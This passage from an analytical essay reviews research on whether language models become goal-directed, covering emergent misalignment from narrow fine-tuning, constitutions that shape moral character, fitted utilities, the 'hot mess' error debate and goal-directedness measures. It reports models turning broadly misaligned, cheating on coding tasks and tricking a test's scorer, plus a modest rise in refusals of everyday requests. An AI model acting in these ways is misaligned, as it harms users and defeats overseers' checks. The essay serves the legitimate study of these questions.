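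The adapter's 18,944 parameters likewise measure how much must be added to a model that can already recognise misconduct, and they indicate almost nothing about the size of the mechanism they activate. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that the structure behind good planning in humans is itself simple. A small change can activate a simple mechanism or a complex one, so the adapter's small size doesn't support his claim.

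Reinforcement learning offers more evidence that the model already has the representation it needs to become broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers, and it too became misaligned in general. The reward is one number per answer, which is far too little information to teach a model a detailed way of behaving badly. They conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the training uses a representation the model already had.

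A rival explanation is that fine-tuning mainly damages the model's earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this. Fine-tuning on even the most popular human answers to chemistry questions caused some broad misalignment, though less than fine-tuning on the least popular ones. But Wang and colleagues found that the misalignment was just as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so damage to that training can't be the whole explanation.

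### Training that spreads good conduct

If bad conduct spreads from a narrow source, good conduct might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning with conversations in which it was rewarded for 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They gave a second model the same amount of training, all of it ordinary. The first model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, and its average score across all 53 was about nine percentage points higher.

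In a stricter experiment, all the special conversations were about health. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On programming tasks that tempt a model to cheat, for example, its score for good behaviour rose from 13.6% to 40%. Another model, trained on the full set of conversations but rewarded for ordinary helpfulness, showed no significant gain on a representative selection of tests, so the conversations alone don't explain the general improvement.

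The model with all 15 traits did significantly worse on three of the 53 tests. It also refused 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5% for the second model. The health-only model's gain on the test closest to Betley's original questions was small enough to be due to chance.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that the trained model was harder to corrupt. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, its score on general misalignment fell by 8 points, compared with 36 for an earlier model. But the earlier model had no reinforcement learning, so any long course of it might have given the same protection.

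They are also unsure how novel their tests were. A question about a medical claim and a programming task with a loophole look quite different, but a tendency to be honest would help with both, so Ngo could call the two strongly similar.

### The consequentialist constitution

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a small model, Mistral-7B, different moral characters. They started with a version that would help with almost anything. They used a larger model to rewrite its harmful answers to fit one of four constitutions (lists of principles), then trained copies of Mistral-7B on the rewritten answers. Three constitutions were based on the moral theories of consequentialism, deontology (which puts duties and prohibitions before results) and virtue ethics. The fourth required the model to be subordinate to humans.

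Here, "consequentialist" refers to the moral view, not to consequentialist cognition. A model can learn to defend that view without being able to plan, for example, a train journey.

Some copies learned from answers about many kinds of harm. Others learned only from answers about harassment, with anything related to weapons filtered out. Still others learned only from answers about illegal acts, with misinformation filtered out. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model then complied with.

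| Constitution | All requests, after broad training | All requests, after harassment only | All requests, after illegal acts only | Chemical and biological requests, after harassment only | Misinformation requests, after illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 97.6 | 90.7 |
| Virtue ethics | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 | 44.3 | 13.3 |
| Deontology | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 36.7 | 15.2 |
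| Consequentialism | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 31.9 | 24.4 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 44.3 | 28.9 |

Narrow training generalised considerably, but it was much less effective than broad training. After training only on harassment, every model still complied with about a third or more of the chemical and biological requests. The consequentialist model was the safest after this narrow training, whereas the virtue-ethics model was the safest after broad training.

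The models' moral views generalised along with their refusals. The researchers asked each model whether it would make statements such as "I should try to maximize the happiness of as many people as possible". The starting model's answers matched utilitarianism, a form of consequentialism, on 61% of the relevant statements and deontology on 63%. These figures were 84% and 32% after the consequentialist training on harassment, and 35% and 96% after the deontological training on harassment. The exception was the subordinate model, which after broad training agreed less often than the starting model with statements about deferring to authority, mostly because it hedged.

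Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that each constitution evoked a distinct ethical character. This goes a little further than the evidence, because the models may partly have learned phrases. The deontological model explained itself by saying each person has "inviolable moral standing", a phrase from its constitution that it could easily have picked up from the rewritten answers. The researchers also examined what the models would say, but didn't test whether the consequentialist one would choose differently if an action's results changed.

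### A goal or a character?

On one reading of these experiments, bad training gives a model an aim, such as harming its users, and the model then works out how to pursue it in each new context. Flawed code, a dangerous dose and a ruinous investment have little in common except the harm they do. The result with the computer security class also fits this reading, since the code was the same and only its purpose differed. If this reading is right, emergent misalignment occurs when a model carries one goal into new contexts and uses means-end reasoning to pursue it there.

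On the other reading, training selects one of the personas that Amodei says models learn from human text. Wang and colleagues lean towards this reading, and suggest that training on bad answers strengthens the characters that would give them. Some of the reasoning models they trained referred to a "bad boy persona" before answering.

The second reading fits the evidence better so far. A villain in a comedy would advise someone to rob a bank, but this is a poor way to hurt anyone because hardly any reader will follow the advice. A model that aimed at harm would be more effective if its advice sounded sensible. Most of these tests also consist of a single question and answer, so the models rarely had to plan. But both readings could be true, since a character can have aims and some fictional villains plan carefully.

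An experimenter could test whether a model is playing a villain or pursuing harm by making the wicked-sounding choice harmless. Suppose a model trained on ruinous financial advice has to send a customer one of two letters. One is threatening but moves her savings into a safe account. The other is warm and polite but moves them into a fund that is about to collapse. A model playing a villain should send the threatening letter, while one that aims to make her lose money should send the polite one. The experimenter would then swap the two accounts and keep each letter's tone the same. If the model chose the letter that loses her money both times, and chose the harmful option in similar tests in medicine and programming, that would be good evidence that it has a goal and pursues it by predicting outcomes. The experimenter would first have to check that the model can predict which letter would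 lose the customer more money.

A second experiment could test whether the misalignment direction is part of the model's planner. Researchers could remove the direction and give the model disguised Blocksworld puzzles, which have no moral content. If the model's advice became harmless and its puzzle scores stayed the same, the direction would affect what the model uses its planning for, or only its manner, and the planner would be somewhere else in the model. If the scores fell too, the direction might carry part of the planner, but the researchers would have to rule out general damage. Wang and colleagues had to limit how strongly they changed a feature because too large a change makes a model incoherent, and an incoherent model would fail the puzzles even if the direction played no part in planning.

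## Do the choices of more capable models become more coherent?

Yudkowsky forecast in 2021 that a neural network trained until it solves lots of novel problems will tend to assign weights to outcomes and paths, multiply them, and use the products to choose between plans. A fair test requires researchers to record the weights a model assigns before they look at the choices they want to predict. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) with 23 language models, including GPT-4o and much smaller ones.

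The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options because some models favour one letter.

### Fitting the utilities

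A model doesn't always give the same answer twice, so Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome's utility vary from one occasion to the next. It follows a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ turns a number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(0.5) is 69% and Φ(1) is 84%.

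Suppose a model chooses a horse over a kayak 84% of the time, and a kayak over a parrot 69% of the time. For simplicity, we give every outcome a variance of 0.5, so that the square root of the sum of any two variances is 1. The horse's mean must then be 1 above the kayak's, and the kayak's 0.5 above the parrot's. Only the differences matter, so we can set the parrot's mean at 0, which puts the kayak's at 0.5 and the horse's at 1.5. We then predict that the model will choose the horse over the parrot Φ(1.5), or 93%, of the time. We can test this prediction by asking it to choose between the two.

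It might choose the parrot 84% of the time instead. Its preferences would then go in a circle, like the collector's with his paintings, and no utilities could match them. If we changed all three percentages to 84% and kept the variances fixed, the best fit would give the horse, the kayak and the parrot equal utilities and predict a 50% chance of either choice in every pair.

To score each model, the researchers held back some pairs of outcomes and checked how often the fitted utilities predicted which outcome the model preferred. They also checked sets of three outcomes for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets, and the largest models did so in less than 1%.

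The test for expected utility used lotteries. A 50% chance of the horse and a 50% chance of the parrot should have a utility of 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.75, so the model should prefer the lottery to the kayak, but not to the horse. If its choices imply that the lottery has a utility of only 0.3, the error is 0.45. The average error was smaller in models that did better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The same was true when the models had to judge the chances themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 American election roughly matched the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

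As models became more capable, they also increasingly valued some situations as means, according to where those situations were likely to lead. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with 20 scenarios in which two starting points could each lead to a good or a bad ending, with different probabilities. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely, so the method doesn't automatically produce it.

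The results with lotteries and scenarios are the closest anyone has come to confirming Yudkowsky's forecast, since they suggest that the models combine an outcome's value with its likelihood. But part of the trend could come from better reading comprehension. A small model that misunderstands the questions will answer partly at random, which makes it look incoherent whatever its preferences are. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and they suspect that overlapping training text is a cause. A model might therefore have learned how people generally rank events and be repeating that ranking consistently, without having any aim of its own.

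### Does the question create the preference?

In the result that shocked people most widely, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's fitted utilities that the model would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison between countries using a five-point scale whose midpoint meant the lives were equally valuable. GPT-4o consistently chose the midpoint. When the researchers removed it, forcing the model to favour one side, a ranking of countries appeared again.

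The same problem would arise if the woman who couldn't choose between her wedding album and a Fabergé egg filled in a form that accepted only "A" or "B". She would have to tick one, and someone reading the form would think her preferences were complete.

*Utility Engineering* offers a partial reply by showing how a model can express indifference even when it has to choose. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. When the researchers raised the money to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they cut it to $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. So answering "A" both times seems to mean that GPT-4o values $3,000 and a car about equally. Averaging the two orders turns these answers into a 50% preference, and utilities fitted to the averages predicted the models' other choices better.

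This answers the objection about order but not the one about the missing midpoint. If GPT-4o had been indifferent between the lives in that sense, averaging should have produced equal values. It may have a preference that it uses only when it must choose. This could be a tie-breaker, like that of a doctor who thinks two patients equally deserving and treats the younger, but one extra life would overturn a tie-breaker and the calculated rate was ten to one, so the preference may be stronger. In either case, the utilities fitted to one kind of question didn't predict the answers to another.

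Mazeika and colleagues did test smaller changes. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, replaced the labels "A" and "B", reworded the question and placed it after long software records. GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same, but it had to pick one of two options each time, and none of the changes redescribed the outcomes. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) sets out a harder test, which includes changing how a choice between two treatment programmes describes the people they save.

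*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examined models that estimate what a described person would like. If a model estimates that a lamp is worth $40 to a customer, it should also judge that buying the lamp for $30 leaves her $10 better off. The paper tested whether one stable utility in dollars could reproduce a model's average judgements across formats like these, and concluded that the judgements were not consistent. A model's estimate of someone else's wishes isn't its own preference, but this is another case in which a model's answer depends on how the question is asked.

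### Will a model work for what it prefers?

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, June 2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, on choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. The basic finding of *Utility Engineering* therefore holds up well in newer models, as long as the question is a forced choice.

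Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models writing tasks and told them that if their work won a competition, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome. A model might write one grant proposal to fund a policy from the top third of its ranking, and another to fund a policy from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without knowing what each would fund.

| What changed in the instructions | How often the first version won |
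|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Strong urging to do well instead of none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

Across 8,400 pairs, the preferred outcome made no reliable difference to the quality of the models' writing. The models could do better, because they did when urged to. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but disbelief can't be the whole explanation, because a harmful cause that was just as imaginary made their writing worse. That effect could be a trained reflex, since the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid.

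The result is compatible with the models having real preferences and leaving them out of their work, just as a conscientious translator does her best whichever charity receives her fee, even if she prefers one of them. But it counts against treating the fitted utilities as a goal that guides a model everywhere. Zhou and Ackerman report that another 2026 study found that models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

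Mazeika and colleagues had also tried open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities seem to carry over best when a new situation is also a choice between outcomes, and worst when the model has to put effort into some other task. Ngo would expect this, because the successes are the cases most similar to the original questions.

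### Consistent mistakes and scattered ones

A model that competently pursues a wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far the mistakes of language models have this pattern. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a kitchen scale reads 3 grams too high every time. Its average squared error is 9, all of it bias. A second scale that reads 3 grams too high half the time and 3 grams too low the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it is variance. A third scale reads 1 gram too high half the time and 5 grams too high the other half. It is 3 grams too high on average, and each reading is 2 grams from that average, so bias contributes 9 and variance contributes 4 to its average squared error of 13. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of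 the error "error-incoherence", which is 4/13, or 31%, for the third scale.

On a multiple-choice question, a model shows bias when it tends to pick the same wrong answer, and variance when it switches between answers. The researchers used a version of the formula suited to each kind of test and collected at least 30 answers to each question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk.

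The models' errors became more scattered as their reasoning got longer. Harder questions require more reasoning, so the researchers also split each model's answers to the same question into a longer half and a shorter half. Variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

However, uncertainty might make a model both reason for longer and change its answer from one attempt to the next. When models were given a larger reasoning budget, the share of variance fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4, which suggests that extra reasoning doesn't cause the inconsistency by itself.

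The effect of size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less scattered on easy questions and somewhat more scattered on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. They seemed to learn which point to aim for sooner than they learned to keep moving towards it over many steps.

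Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. They give two reasons why this might continue. Very few of the ways a language model can behave amount to optimising one fixed thing, and random errors tend to accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. Averaging several answers reduces these errors, because an average of ten has a tenth of the variance of a single answer. If variance starts as half the error, this cuts its share of the remaining error to 0.05/0.55, or 9%. But an AI can't average ten attempts at an action it can't undo, such as deleting a customer's files.

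Hägele and colleagues don't claim that consistent failures will disappear. In their tests, the right answer was clear and developers hadn't rewarded the wrong thing. Where developers do reward the wrong thing, they worry that bias will come to dominate. The attack on Hugging Face may be an example, since the agents' most common reason for joining in was to trick the test's scorer. However, the agents weren't acting independently.

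### Is variance incoherence?

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper and its publicity shift from a technical meaning of "incoherence" to the everyday one. He thinks the paper's conclusions about future alignment wouldn't follow even if the experiments had had the opposite results. A commenter on RobertM's piece adds that variance's share of the error has little or nothing to do with whether a system reasons incoherently.

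For example, when an archer has an unsteady hand, her arrows land all round the target and nearly all her error is variance, but she is still aiming at it. If she aimed at the wrong target with the same unsteady hand, her arrows would be both biased and scattered. Bias doesn't show that a system has a goal either. A kitchen scale that always reads 3 grams too high has no goal, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer about chemistry has probably learned a false fact.

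Measuring incoherence as variance's share of error can also mislead, because the share can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, so variance makes up 40% of its error. A larger model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2, so variance makes up 67% of its error. The larger model counts as more incoherent, although its variance is half as large and its total error is 3 rather than 10. Hägele and colleagues themselves point out that the share can rise while the error falls.

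*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit a plausible explanation unrelated to the particular models, so they can't establish a conclusion about those models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the observation but argues that the measure mixes failures with different causes and remedies.

The researchers have since narrowed their language. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence" where a later copy uses "error-incoherence", and *From drift to hot mess failures* reports that the author has suggested a label like "cross-sample error-consistency". The narrower term is better because the experiments don't show whether a model has the same aim each time it attempts a task. They show that repeated attempts at a hard task often fail in different ways, which is useful to know when relying on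 a model.

Another commenter found it absurd that agents would become less coherent as they improve, when developers are competing on METR's tests of how long a task an AI can complete. According to METR's table of January 2026, GPT-4 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5 does so on tasks that would take 214 minutes. A model can't finish a three-hour task unless its actions fit together for most of that time. But Hägele and colleagues measured how models fail, which METR's success rates don't show, so an agent could finish much longer tasks than its predecessor while its remaining failures became more erratic.

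### Using an ability

A model may also fail because it doesn't use an ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it like this:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

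The researchers used a version of Blocksworld in which each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is slightly wrong, so a careful builder measures every block several times. The researchers first tested how well the model could measure blocks when that was its only task. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured just as well during the tower task.

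Suppose that random pairs of blocks make towers of 15 centimetres on average. One model could reach 17.2 by measuring as well as it can, but reaches only 16.6. Its goal-directedness is 1.6/2.2, or 0.73. A second model measures badly and could reach only 16.4 at best. It scores 1 because it makes full use of its ability and reaches 16.4, even though the first model builds taller towers.

Everitt and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but seemed to fall somewhat short when the task involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but built a poor tower without taking them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a tower from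 instructions, but no better than other models when they also had to choose the design. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" closed only part of its gap to full goal-directedness.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. The order was also similar on two other tests, one that counted how many measurements a model took and one that measured how persistently it rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This is some evidence that a model's tendency to use its abilities doesn't depend entirely on the task. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and several shared the same steps. Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains before anyone treats the measure as established. They also had to leave out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies.

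The measure is also ambiguous because a model that takes measurements well as a separate task, but badly as part of a larger one, may lack the ability to combine skills. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to combine the steps, which makes this explanation less likely. Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, in which case taking fewer measurements would serve an aim that the instructions didn't mention.

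### How the findings fit together

Mazeika's and Hägele's results are mostly compatible because the two studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues found that capable models rank outcomes consistently when they have to choose between descriptions. Hägele and colleagues found that the same kind of model makes scattered mistakes on hard tasks. A model could rank outcomes consistently, never act on that ranking, and still make different mistakes each time it attempts a hard task.

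We can't predict how well a model will write from its fitted utilities, and we couldn't predict what its next mistake will look like from either those utilities or a steady record on long tasks. Similarly, we learned little about the Dutch adults' other choices from how consistently they divided money between two accounts.

A model can also behave consistently for reasons unrelated to its aims. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong goals could behave well when that serves those goals, and argues for examining models' internal workings as well as their behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and the probes were more accurate in larger models. But researchers would still have to edit this activity, as they did with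 the Sokoban network, to find out whether the model uses it when it plans.

Yudkowsky's forecast was about choosing between plans. The forced choices come closest to his idea of weighing value by likelihood, but they don't require a plan. The long tasks do, but they don't show how much weight the model gives each outcome. None of these experiments tested whether utilities fitted in one setting predict which plan a model will carry out in another. The nearest attempt was Zhou and Ackerman's competition, where the utilities predicted almost nothing.
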